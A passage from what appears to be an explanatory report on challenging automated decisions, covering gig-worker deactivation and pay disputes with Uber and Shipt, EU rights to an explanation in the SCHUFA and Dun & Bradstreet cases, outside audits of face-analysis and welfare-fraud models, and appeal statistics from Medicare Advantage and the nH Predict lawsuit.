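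Until June 2027, the city's labour office can enforce the ordinance's procedural rules but doesn't judge whether a deactivation was justified.

Ride-hailing drivers are covered by a Washington State law instead, and the Drivers Union represents them in appeals. Drivers who wrongly lost their accounts can seek the pay they missed, which has to be calculated from their past earnings. *FareShare* (2025) describes software that calculates this for union staff. For three months from December 2024, researchers studied how the staff used it, partly to see whether it made claims faster and more accurate. The union was still using it when they wrote up the results.

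This is rather indirect evidence of the laws' effect. It shows that drivers use their rights often enough for a union to want special software, and that even a good appeals procedure creates a lot of work. It doesn't show that platforms now deactivate fewer people by mistake. Checking that would require the number of deactivations and reinstatements before and after each law, and the platforms hold most of those figures.

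### Workers collect their own pay data

Drivers know immediately when they lose an account, but a change in pay is much harder to detect because each worker sees only their own jobs, which vary anyway. Workers have responded by pooling their records.

Shipt, an American grocery delivery company, used to pay its shoppers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it switched to a formula it didn't disclose. Researchers and the worker group Coworker.org built the Shipt Calculator, which let workers pool their pay records by text message. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) analysed data from 140 workers in the summer of 2020 and found that average pay per order had gone up, but almost half of the workers had received an unannounced pay cut, and many had worked shifts that paid less than their state's minimum wage.

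Shipt had told workers that average base pay was "consistent overall, and slightly higher in some markets". The workers' data doesn't contradict this, because the average could rise while many people lost money. A worker whose pay had fallen had no way to tell whether the formula or a bad month was the cause.

The larger British study, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* by Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), used data obtained under the GDPR. Worker Info Exchange filed access requests for drivers, and 258 of them shared what Uber sent back, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with drivers and organisers to choose what to measure, including in a workshop with 15 drivers. They particularly wanted to know what had happened after February 2023, when Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London. Until then, drivers had received a fixed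 share of the fare, most recently 75%. Under the new system, Uber set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It also stopped showing drivers the fare and barred them from asking passengers about it.

The data was awkward to use. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, with no trip number to connect a fare to a payment, so the researchers matched them by time. The passenger's fare was also missing for the year before dynamic pricing began.

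Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count all the time a driver is logged in and available. Uber prefers to count only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, and by that measure pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the difference is unpaid waiting. In most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

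Uber said its average share of the fare had stayed at about 25%, and the study found the same. But the money Uber kept for each hour a driver was on a trip rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024. This is possible because Uber now takes a larger share of expensive trips. For example, if Uber takes a fixed 25% of two fares of £10 and £40, it keeps £12.50. If it takes 10% of the £10 fare and 40% of the £40 fare, the two percentages still average 25%, but it keeps £17. A driver who sees only an average percentage can't detect this increase.

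Pay also became harder to predict. The researchers trained a statistical model on trips from 2022 and tested it on trips from 2023, and its predictions were worse than guessing the average payment for every trip. Drivers' past experience had become much less useful for judging which trips were worth taking. The change may not be permanent, since a model trained on trips from 2023 predicted pay in 2024 well.

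Binns and colleagues could follow 114 Uber drivers through the year before dynamic pricing and the year after. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. This result can't be generalised to the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, because the drivers in the study had volunteered through a campaign group and may have had more problems with Uber than most. Litigation Finance Insider later cited it as showing that 82% of UK drivers earn less under dynamic pricing. Binns and colleagues also say that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes, such as an increase in the number of drivers.

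Still, nobody outside Uber could have produced most of these figures without the drivers' access requests. A similar American project, FairFare, collected drivers' data to estimate what share of fares platforms keep, and it influenced a Colorado law that requires companies to disclose more about fares. Workers' data can evidently help change transparency rules, but it did not force Shipt or Uber to change their pay systems.

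### Why dismissals are easier to win than pay

In the European cases, drivers who lost their accounts won rulings that the deactivations were unlawful, and the regulator's largest fine was also for deactivation. On pay, drivers won an explanation of Ola's deductions and a right to know how Uber sets fares, but no court in these cases ordered a platform to raise its pay or give up its formula. There are few cases, but there are good reasons to expect this pattern.

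Data protection law fits dismissals better than pay. Losing an account is one event with an obvious effect, while a low fare is trivial by itself, and the drivers had to appeal before a court would consider fares together. Dismissals are also easier to remedy, because a platform can have a person review each deactivation, but no one could review every fare before a passenger gets into the car. Uber could also argue that automated pricing is necessary for its contract with drivers, which is one of the exceptions to Article 22. Even if a person did approve every fare, the fares could stay just as low, because data protection law regulates how a company makes a decision and sets no standard for a fair price.

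Employment law does have such standards, including minimum wages and collective agreements, but drivers first have to show that it covers them. The most valuable British win on pay, which had little to do with algorithms, came in 2021, when the UK Supreme Court held that Uber drivers were workers, which entitles them to the minimum wage, and agreed that their working time included waiting for trips. Binns and colleagues say that Uber has complied only partly, because it still doesn't pay for the waiting. In the Netherlands, the FNV union wanted the taxi industry's collective agreement to cover Uber's drivers. A lower court had agreed that they were employees, but in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to give that status to every driver, according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions.

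Pay changes can also divide workers. Some drivers earned more after dynamic pricing, and some Shipt shoppers did well from the new formula, whereas few drivers, if any, gain when Uber wrongly deactivates another. Platforms also have far more to lose in disputes over pay, since reinstating a few drivers costs Uber very little, while changing how it divides fares would affect its income from every trip.

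A lawsuit filed in September 2026 will test how much these obstacles matter. A foundation set up by Worker Info Exchange is suing Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of about 241,000 drivers in seven countries, including Britain. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, argues that Uber's pay-setting and ride allocation are themselves unlawful automated decisions. The foundation asks the court to stop them, make Uber destroy the personal data used in its pricing models, and award damages. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that Uber categorically rejects the allegations.

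The foundation hired the economics consultancy Oxera to calculate the losses from drivers' trip data. Oxera's preliminary estimate is that 66.7% of the British drivers in the data lost income, on average £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48% lost hourly income, on average €7,508 a year. The claimant paid for these estimates, so Uber's experts will no doubt challenge them. The Dutch figure also implies that just over half of the drivers lost no hourly income, which could make it harder to argue that the system harmed drivers as a group. But for the first time in these disputes, drivers have a pay claim large enough to threaten Uber's business model, and a litigation funder to pay for it.

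Britain's Trades Union Congress wants legislation instead. In a report covered by Partington (2026) in May, it called for a ban on dynamic pay.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in October 2024, partly in response to disputes like these. Its preamble warns that unregulated algorithms can increase surveillance, imbalances of power and opaque decision-making. The directive requires member states to presume that platform workers are employees when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls them, though the platform can rebut this presumption. Most of its rules on algorithms also protect people who are truly self-employed.

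A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks, and if the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct the decision or pay compensation. The staff who oversee the software need the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This directly addresses the weakness the appeal court found in Uber's review, where nobody could tell what the two employees had contributed.

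Workers can also demand an explanation of any decision that software made *or supported*. That closes the gap Metikoš described, because a platform can no longer avoid explaining the software by adding a human reviewer. The right covers decisions about pay, although a human doesn't have to make those decisions. A courier will be able to ask why a delivery paid so little, but the platform can explain the pay accurately without changing it.

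Consultation may matter more for pay. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated management systems or change them substantially. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert if the representatives need one. Platforms must also involve the representatives in assessing, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect people. If such rules had applied when Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers' representatives could have asked for the distribution of pay before the change instead of spending two years reconstructing it afterwards, though they still couldn't have vetoed the change. The duty to consult also covers only employees' representatives, so its value to drivers depends on employment status, which FNV failed to win for all of Uber's Dutch drivers.

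Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It is too soon for a reliable list of those that did, because the European Commission has to check whether the laws governments report to it cover the whole directive. The Commission usually opens proceedings against late states a month or two after a deadline. A directive generally doesn't let one private party sue another until national law gives effect to it, so a courier in a late state can't yet enforce the new rights against a platform in court, though the courier can still use the GDPR. The new rights don't cover British drivers, who brought most of the Amsterdam cases.

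## Rights to an explanation and audits by outsiders

Uber's drivers had to sue the company or pool their records before they could say much about what its software did. Most people who want to contest an automated decision also know little beyond the result. An applicant refused credit can't show that the lender used an old address, or gave too much weight to a debt repaid years ago, without learning how the decision was made. The law can force a system's owner to explain it. If it doesn't, outsiders can test the system or collect its past decisions to measure what it does.

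### How European law arrived at a right to an explanation

For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the regulation mentions explaining a decision only in recital 71, part of its preamble. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) interpreted Article 22 as merely a right to stop the processing unless a human reviews the decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) still found no general right to an explanation.

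The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 for the first time in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case began when a lender refused a man credit because of his score from SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau. He asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase data about him, according to a lawyer's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a probability and that the lender made the decision. If the court had accepted this, applicants could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have owed them one and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

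The CJEU (2023) rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. But the man still had no explanation of his score. The National Law Review reports that his case went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

An Austrian case, CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), then tested what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a bad risk. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the logic behind the assessment. The bureau challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It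 had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which the court considered inadequate. The bureau disclosed nothing more after the ruling, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the bureau had done enough.

CK took the city to court, and the judge appointed an expert to determine what the bureau should hand over. The expert listed the data about CK that went into the score, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation. The judge had good reason to want such a check, because the information the bureau had given CK showed that her credit was very good, although its actual assessment had cost her the contract.

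In February 2025 the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The court didn't adopt the expert's list, but it required the bureau to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that CK could understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The bureau also had to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one it had shown her.

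The weakest part of the judgment is the court's suggestion that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result. As Huang and Grote's distinction between recourse and contestation implies, such information helps CK get the next phone contract, but doesn't show whether the bureau was entitled to rate her as it did. She would also have to take the bureau's word for it, and the company's interests are opposed to hers. The title of the 2022 paper on post-hoc explanations identifies this conflict. Most people couldn't have read the expert's list, but another expert could have used it to catch a false explanation.

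More than five years after first winning in court, CK had a stronger right, but her enforcement case in Vienna was still unfinished. Another Austrian complainant did somewhat better. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a credit bureau that answered an access request in 2018 with three pages, denying that it made automated decisions or held specific scores for the complainant. The court case revealed that the bureau had sent companies two scores in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good credit. In May 2025 the court gave the bureau four weeks to explain properly. The complainant had waited six and a half years for this ruling, and without a court case the scores might never have been disclosed.

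### Four claimants against SCHUFA

For a decade, trade secrecy gave German credit bureaus a strong defence against demands to explain their scores. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, noted that German courts had treated scoring algorithms and their weights as trade secrets since a Federal Court of Justice ruling in 2014. The bureau in that case revealed only generalities, such as that missed payments and frequent moves lower a score. Even after the EU court's 2023 ruling, applicants also had to prove that a lender had relied heavily on the score, although they couldn't see inside the lender's systems. OLG Nürnberg (2025), an appeal court, put this burden entirely on the applicant, reasoning that the bureau couldn't see how lenders made their decisions either.

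On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on claims against SCHUFA by four people who wanted to know how it had calculated their scores from the stored data. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) explains that the letters they received in 2023 listed this data and the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous year, along with a rating level, the probability that the person would pay, and a risk rating for each type of data. An appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell them more, but the Federal Court of Justice set those orders aside. The Dresden court must hear the cases again, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

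SCHUFA celebrated the result, but the court's written reasons are much less favourable to it. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) discusses these reasons. Where a score was decisive for a contract, SCHUFA must tell the person how it rated each kind of data and how much relative weight each rating had. It can't refuse just by calling the method a secret. The court also criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), consumers now only need to show at first that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company turned them down soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. Letters like those from 2023 don't satisfy the duty to explain where it applies.

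The right exists only once a score has had consequences. Someone who only wants to know how SCHUFA rates them can't demand the weights, and the court doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers' own information. Hubrig objects in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) that people can look inside the system only after they have lost the loan or the flat. In her view, a right that should give people control over their own data then only helps them limit the damage.

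She is right that the timing matters, because a person about to apply for a mortgage would much rather find a mistake beforehand. The GDPR's wording also leaves some room for a broader right, since it requires meaningful information about the logic "at least" for Article 22 decisions. But everyone can still see their stored data before they apply, and factual errors are usually in that data, not in the model's weights.

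So far, the four claimants have received only the letters from 2023. The Dresden court has to decide which of their scores mattered and how much detail SCHUFA owes them, and the claimants have to rewrite two requests that were too vague. They may end up with a careful explanation of a formula that is being phased out. SCHUFA launched a new score on 17 March 2026, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*, and anyone can look up its 12 criteria without suing. The litigation may have encouraged this change, but SCHUFA could also have had commercial reasons.

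### The source code of a Spanish subsidy program

Civio, a Spanish journalism foundation, went beyond asking for an explanation and requested the source code of BOSCO, a government program that electricity suppliers use to check whether customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio had built an online tool to help people check their eligibility, and it learned that BOSCO was rejecting some who seemed to qualify.

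Civio asked for the program's code in 2018 under Spain's transparency law, which doesn't require an applicant to be a victim of the system. Civio therefore avoided the problem of proof that held up SCHUFA's critics. After the national transparency council intervened, the government had to release technical documents and test results, which helped Civio show that the program didn't follow the subsidy's rules. But the government kept the code secret, citing intellectual property and security, and two courts agreed.

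Civio won the right to BOSCO's code after seven years, when the Spanish Supreme Court ruled in its favour in September 2025. The court recognised a public interest in knowing how the state's automated decisions work, and held that neither intellectual property nor a general concern about security justified withholding the code. The ruling didn't automatically reopen anyone's application, so a household that BOSCO had wrongly refused would still have to claim its discount.

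Source code is particularly useful for a program like BOSCO, which applies conditions set by a regulation, because a programmer can compare the code with the regulation and see where they differ. The code of a machine-learning model is less informative, because most of the model's behaviour depends on numbers it learned from data. Civio's victory is therefore a stronger precedent for benefit calculators than for fraud prediction or credit scores.

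### Testing companies that nobody has to explain to

Outsiders can audit a system's outputs without its code or an explanation of how it works. The best-known early example is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled them by sex and skin type. They then used commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) to classify each face as male or female.

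None of the three products was wrong more than 0.8% of the time on lighter-skinned men, but their error rates on darker-skinned women ranged from about 21% to 35%. The companies could advertise good overall accuracy because the average hid this difference.

All three companies released new versions, and Buolamwini tested them again with Inioluwa Deborah Raji in August 2018. Their study, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), used the same photographs but added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that sold similar software and that the first audit hadn't named. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

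| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named in the first audit) | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 22.5% |

Microsoft's figures alone can't show whether the audit changed anything, because image recognition was improving quickly at the time and Microsoft might have fixed its software anyway. Amazon and Kairos provide a comparison, since they worked in the same market with access to the same research. If general progress explained the improvement, their error rates should also have been low by August 2018, but they were about as high as the named companies' rates had been before the first audit. This is better evidence than most cases in this field offer. Nobody can observe, for example, what would have happened in England if students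 hadn't protested about their grades.

The comparison isn't an experiment, because nobody assigned the five companies at random. Without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, we also don't know whether their results had once been even worse. The named companies knew which test they had failed, so some of their progress may have been specific to that kind of photograph. IBM's system still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

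Gender classification was also easy to test. Anyone could buy access to the software, and every photograph had an agreed correct answer. The companies could fix the fault by training on better data, without giving up a product or paying anyone. But the fix didn't address the concerns of people who object to face analysis however accurate it is.

### Auditing a welfare agency from its past decisions

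Outsiders who want to audit a welfare agency need its records of real decisions, because they can't send it large numbers of test claims. The agency controls those records. In November 2024 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an audit of Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency. Försäkringskassan used a machine-learning model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming a benefit for days at home with a sick child. The agency refused to disclose how the model worked.

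The reporters got data from the inspectorate that supervises the agency. The data covered 6,129 people whose claims the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

The random group made the audit possible. If an agency investigates only people its model has flagged, all the errors and fraud it finds will be among them, and the model will seem to work. A random sample shows roughly how common mistakes are in each group of claimants, so the reporters could compare those rates with the model's selections. They found that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree, and wrongly flagged these groups more often than others. Being flagged can delay a payment and lead to an intrusive investigation.

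The data was seven years old, and the model may have changed since. But the inspectorate had reached a similar conclusion in 2018, when it found that the selection didn't treat people equally. The agency rejected that criticism at the time, and in 2024 it defended the system as lawful. The outside audit brought to public attention a problem the inspectorate already knew about, but neither the auditors nor the inspectorate could order the agency to act.

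In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of two older versions of the model that the national family benefits fund uses to score recipients for possible overpayments. About 32 million people live in households that receive the fund's benefits. The group calculated scores for typical families and found that low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised the score. In October 2024 it and 14 other organisations took these findings to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and asked it to stop the scoring. Much as in the SyRI case, they didn't need to find a family that the model had harmed.

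### The case for secrecy

Companies have sensible reasons to keep a model secret. A credit bureau may spend years working out which data predicts missed payments, and if it has to publish the model's weights, a competitor can copy them for free. Companies would then have little reason to develop better models, and lenders would make more bad loans or charge everyone more to cover the losses.

The CJEU accepted that trade secrets deserve protection, but said the regulator or court that sees the disputed information must weigh both sides' interests. It also ruled out an Austrian provision under which trade secrets generally overrode a person's right of access. PPC Land reports that the bureau's objection failed in the May 2025 case because it never specified what was secret and didn't submit the information despite repeated requests.

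This procedure is a reasonable compromise for the company but less good for the person, who may have to trust a judge's inspection of something they never see. It also requires the judge or regulator to have someone who can understand a model. The Vienna court needed an outside expert just to list what to ask for.

Public agencies more often argue that people would game the system. How serious this is depends on what the system measures. If a credit score rewards paying bills on time and people respond by paying on time, they have become better risks. If it penalises something that only tends to accompany missed payments, such as moving house, people can avoid the penalty without becoming more reliable. The Dutch government's example of claimants leaving their taps running was of this second kind. The argument is very weak in BOSCO's case, because the conditions for the discount are already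 public and an applicant could only cheat by giving false information.

The French fund released its old models but withheld the current one, arguing that disclosure would help fraudsters. Old code gives fraudsters little help and still shows outsiders what kinds of data an agency considers suspicious. But the agency can always reply that it has since fixed any problems they find.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

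Most of these disputes depended on whether a decision was automated enough for the GDPR to apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act mostly avoids that question. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are taken *on the basis of* the output of certain high-risk AI systems, so it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out.

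Under Article 86, the explanation has to come from the deployer, the organisation using the system. A bank would therefore have to explain its own refusal instead of sending the applicant to the credit bureau, SCHUFA. But the bank may know very little about how the score works, and the article requires it to explain the role of the AI system, not the model's inner workings. To get a full explanation, the applicant might need to use Article 86 against the bank and the GDPR against SCHUFA.

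The right covers only systems on the Act's high-risk list, which includes those used to assess creditworthiness, recruit workers and decide eligibility for public benefits. The entry on credit excludes software for detecting financial fraud. A simple formula like the one that cut care hours in Arkansas might not count as AI under the Act.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these rules. The EU has since postponed the main obligations for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. But the rules defining which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, so until December 2027 the other side will probably argue that Article 86 has no systems to apply to yet.

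### Narrower rules on automated decisions

Britain has made it easier to automate decisions. On 5 February 2026, it replaced Article 22 in British law with new rules, which Rijo describes as a move in the opposite direction from the EU's default. Companies can now usually make significant decisions without human involvement even where Article 22's exceptions wouldn't have applied, as long as they inform people, let them comment, and give them human intervention and a way to contest the result. A rejected applicant keeps most of the tools for challenging the decision but loses the argument that the company shouldn't have automated it. That argument is the one that can stop a whole system, and it was the basis of the Dutch fine against Uber.

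The European Commission proposed changes to the EU's version in November 2025. One would allow a company to automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. Drivers and loan applicants can now object that automation was convenient for the company but not necessary, and this change would weaken that objection. The Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) wrote in its *DSB Newsletter* (2025) that the proposal went well beyond technical adjustments, and it expected negotiations to take at least two or three years. The member states have since agreed on their position sooner than that forecast suggested.

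The proposal's change to access requests could matter more for outside audits. It would let organisations refuse requests they consider abusive because the person wants the data for something other than data protection. Companies could try to use this against people who request their records to prepare a lawsuit or to pool them with other people's for research. The British study of Uber's pay relied on drivers requesting and pooling their records, and a similar study in the EU might have to begin with a court case over the drivers' motives.

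## Individual appeals and how often they succeed

Filing an appeal is much easier than carrying out an audit or making a data access request. When an insurer refuses to cover a patient's nursing care, she or her doctor can write to the insurer without knowing what software it used. Large organisations also receive enough appeals for the outcomes to yield useful statistics, though only about the people who appealed.

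### Few patients appeal, and most of them win

Some of the most detailed figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Nearly all members need their insurer's approval in advance, called prior authorisation, for some kinds of care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, analyses what insurers reported to the government. In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

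That works out to about 380,000 successful appeals and more than 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. The data doesn't show which denials involved software, so these rates describe appeals against insurers in general.

Appeal outcomes varied widely by insurer. Kaiser members appealed only 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, while Centene, another large insurer, reversed its denials in 95.5% of appeals.

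Newer figures, for 2025, leave out how many people appealed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. This doesn't show that appeals became less successful after 2024, because the new figures cover fewer insurers, exclude urgent requests, and weight each insurer by its number of members instead of its number of appeals. That weighting gives an insurer like Kaiser, with many members and few appeals, much more influence on the average.

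### Why the success rate isn't the error rate

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 wrong decisions. If 10% of the people who received them appeal and 80% of those win, the agency corrects 8,000 errors and leaves 92,000 in place. An official could truthfully report that 80% of appeals succeed, although appeals corrected only 8% of the errors.

Now suppose a second agency makes only 10,000 wrong decisions, but everyone affected appeals and 80% win. It also reports 10,000 appeals and 8,000 successes, but only 2,000 errors remain. The two agencies have identical appeal statistics, even though the first made ten times as many mistakes.

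The Medicare Advantage figures have the same problem. Even if every denial overturned in 2024 was wrong and every denial upheld on appeal was right, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if all the denials that nobody appealed were right, to about 98%, if they were all wrong.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the success rate higher than the error rate among people who don't appeal. But some people with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal, or don't know that they can. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document the doctor supplied later.

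Estimating how often denials are wrong requires reviewing a random sample of them, whether or not anyone appealed. The US health department's inspector general did this for a 2022 report on denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules, which affects many people when insurers issue millions of denials. Patients won more than 80% of their appeals that year, so treating the appeal success rate as the error rate would have overstated the error rate about sixfold.

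### Nursing care after hospital

The inspector general returned to the subject in June 2026, looking at requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. According to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealth received 42% of the appeals and overturned its denial in 99.7% of them.

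If an insurer reverses almost every denial it reconsiders, its first review may be careless, it may be getting better paperwork the second time, or it may find it cheaper to give in to anyone who complains. In the last case, the success rate mostly measures the insurer's reluctance to argue, and many people who didn't appeal could have got the care by asking again. All three possibilities are bad for patients who need care within days of leaving hospital.

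Appeals over other kinds of care succeeded less often. Patients appealed about a third of denials for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals, and insurers overturned 43% and 36% of the appealed denials, respectively. These rates suggest that insurers don't simply grant every appeal.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, disputes the inspector general's conclusions, saying the findings don't account for wide variations in the cost and quality of this care (Becker's Payer Issues, *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*). Those variations could justify checking requests carefully, but they don't explain why insurers reversed nearly all the nursing-facility denials that patients appealed.

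### What the nH Predict lawsuit has established

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth processed half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's review. It also built nH Predict, the tool at the centre of the best-known lawsuit over software and denied care. nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with similar past patients.

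The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, tells his story and corrects the widespread online claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, the 90% reversal rate covers only about two of every 1,000 patients.

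The alleged 0.2% is also far below the 18% that the inspector general found for nursing-facility admissions. The allegation may be wrong. The figures may also describe different decisions, because Lokken's coverage ended after his care had begun, while the inspector general counted refusals to admit patients.

The plaintiffs sued in November 2023. They say that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and threatened to dismiss employees who didn't follow its predictions. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

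So far, the court has mainly decided which claims can continue and what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. Medicare patients normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. They alleged that whenever a patient won an appeal, UnitedHealth soon issued another denial, and that it paid the few claims that reached the last stages so that nobody could get to court. Judge John Tunheim held in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that, if this was true, finishing the appeals would be futile, and he let the plaintiffs sue without doing so. He had to assume the allegations were true at that stage, so the ruling doesn't confirm them.

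The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. The other two are about UnitedHealth's contract with its members, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about their care. To win, the plaintiffs have to prove that UnitedHealth broke that promise, but not that nH Predict was inaccurate.

A court has ordered UnitedHealth to disclose far more than any individual appeal would reveal. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records on how it evaluated and paid the employees who recommended care, but not the source code or underlying data. The order cites a Senate investigation which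 found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase could be due to nH Predict, given the timing, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, which could explain it instead.

The case is still far from trial. The plaintiffs want damages partly on the theory that members overpaid for their insurance, because their premiums were supposed to buy decisions by clinicians. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars damages claims that challenge prices filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argued that it was too late to raise this defence, but on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to raise it and told the parties to propose new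 deadlines. Under the earlier timetable in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status, and the case was expected to be ready for trial in December 2027. The court hasn't yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, or whether the plaintiffs can represent everyone affected.

### Appeals against content moderation

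Social media platforms also use software to make decisions about individuals, such as removing a post or suspending an account. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software.

Users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays the body's fees and users pay little or nothing, which removes much of the cost that discourages people from suing. But the body's decisions aren't binding, so the platform can refuse to restore a post even when the user wins.

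Platforms have to publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse their decisions. They also have to report the outcomes of disputes before the independent bodies and the share of those bodies' decisions they carried out. Without that share, nobody could tell how many users who won their disputes got their posts or accounts back. Medicare Advantage has no equivalent figure.

These statistics also don't show the error rate among people who never complained. A user whose joke is removed may not bother to appeal, whereas someone who earns a living from an account has a strong reason to fight for it. Results from the independent bodies cover an even smaller group, people who cared enough to take their dispute outside the platform. When a body finds for the user by default because the platform didn't respond, the result doesn't show that the original decision was wrong.

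### Feeling fairly treated and getting a correction

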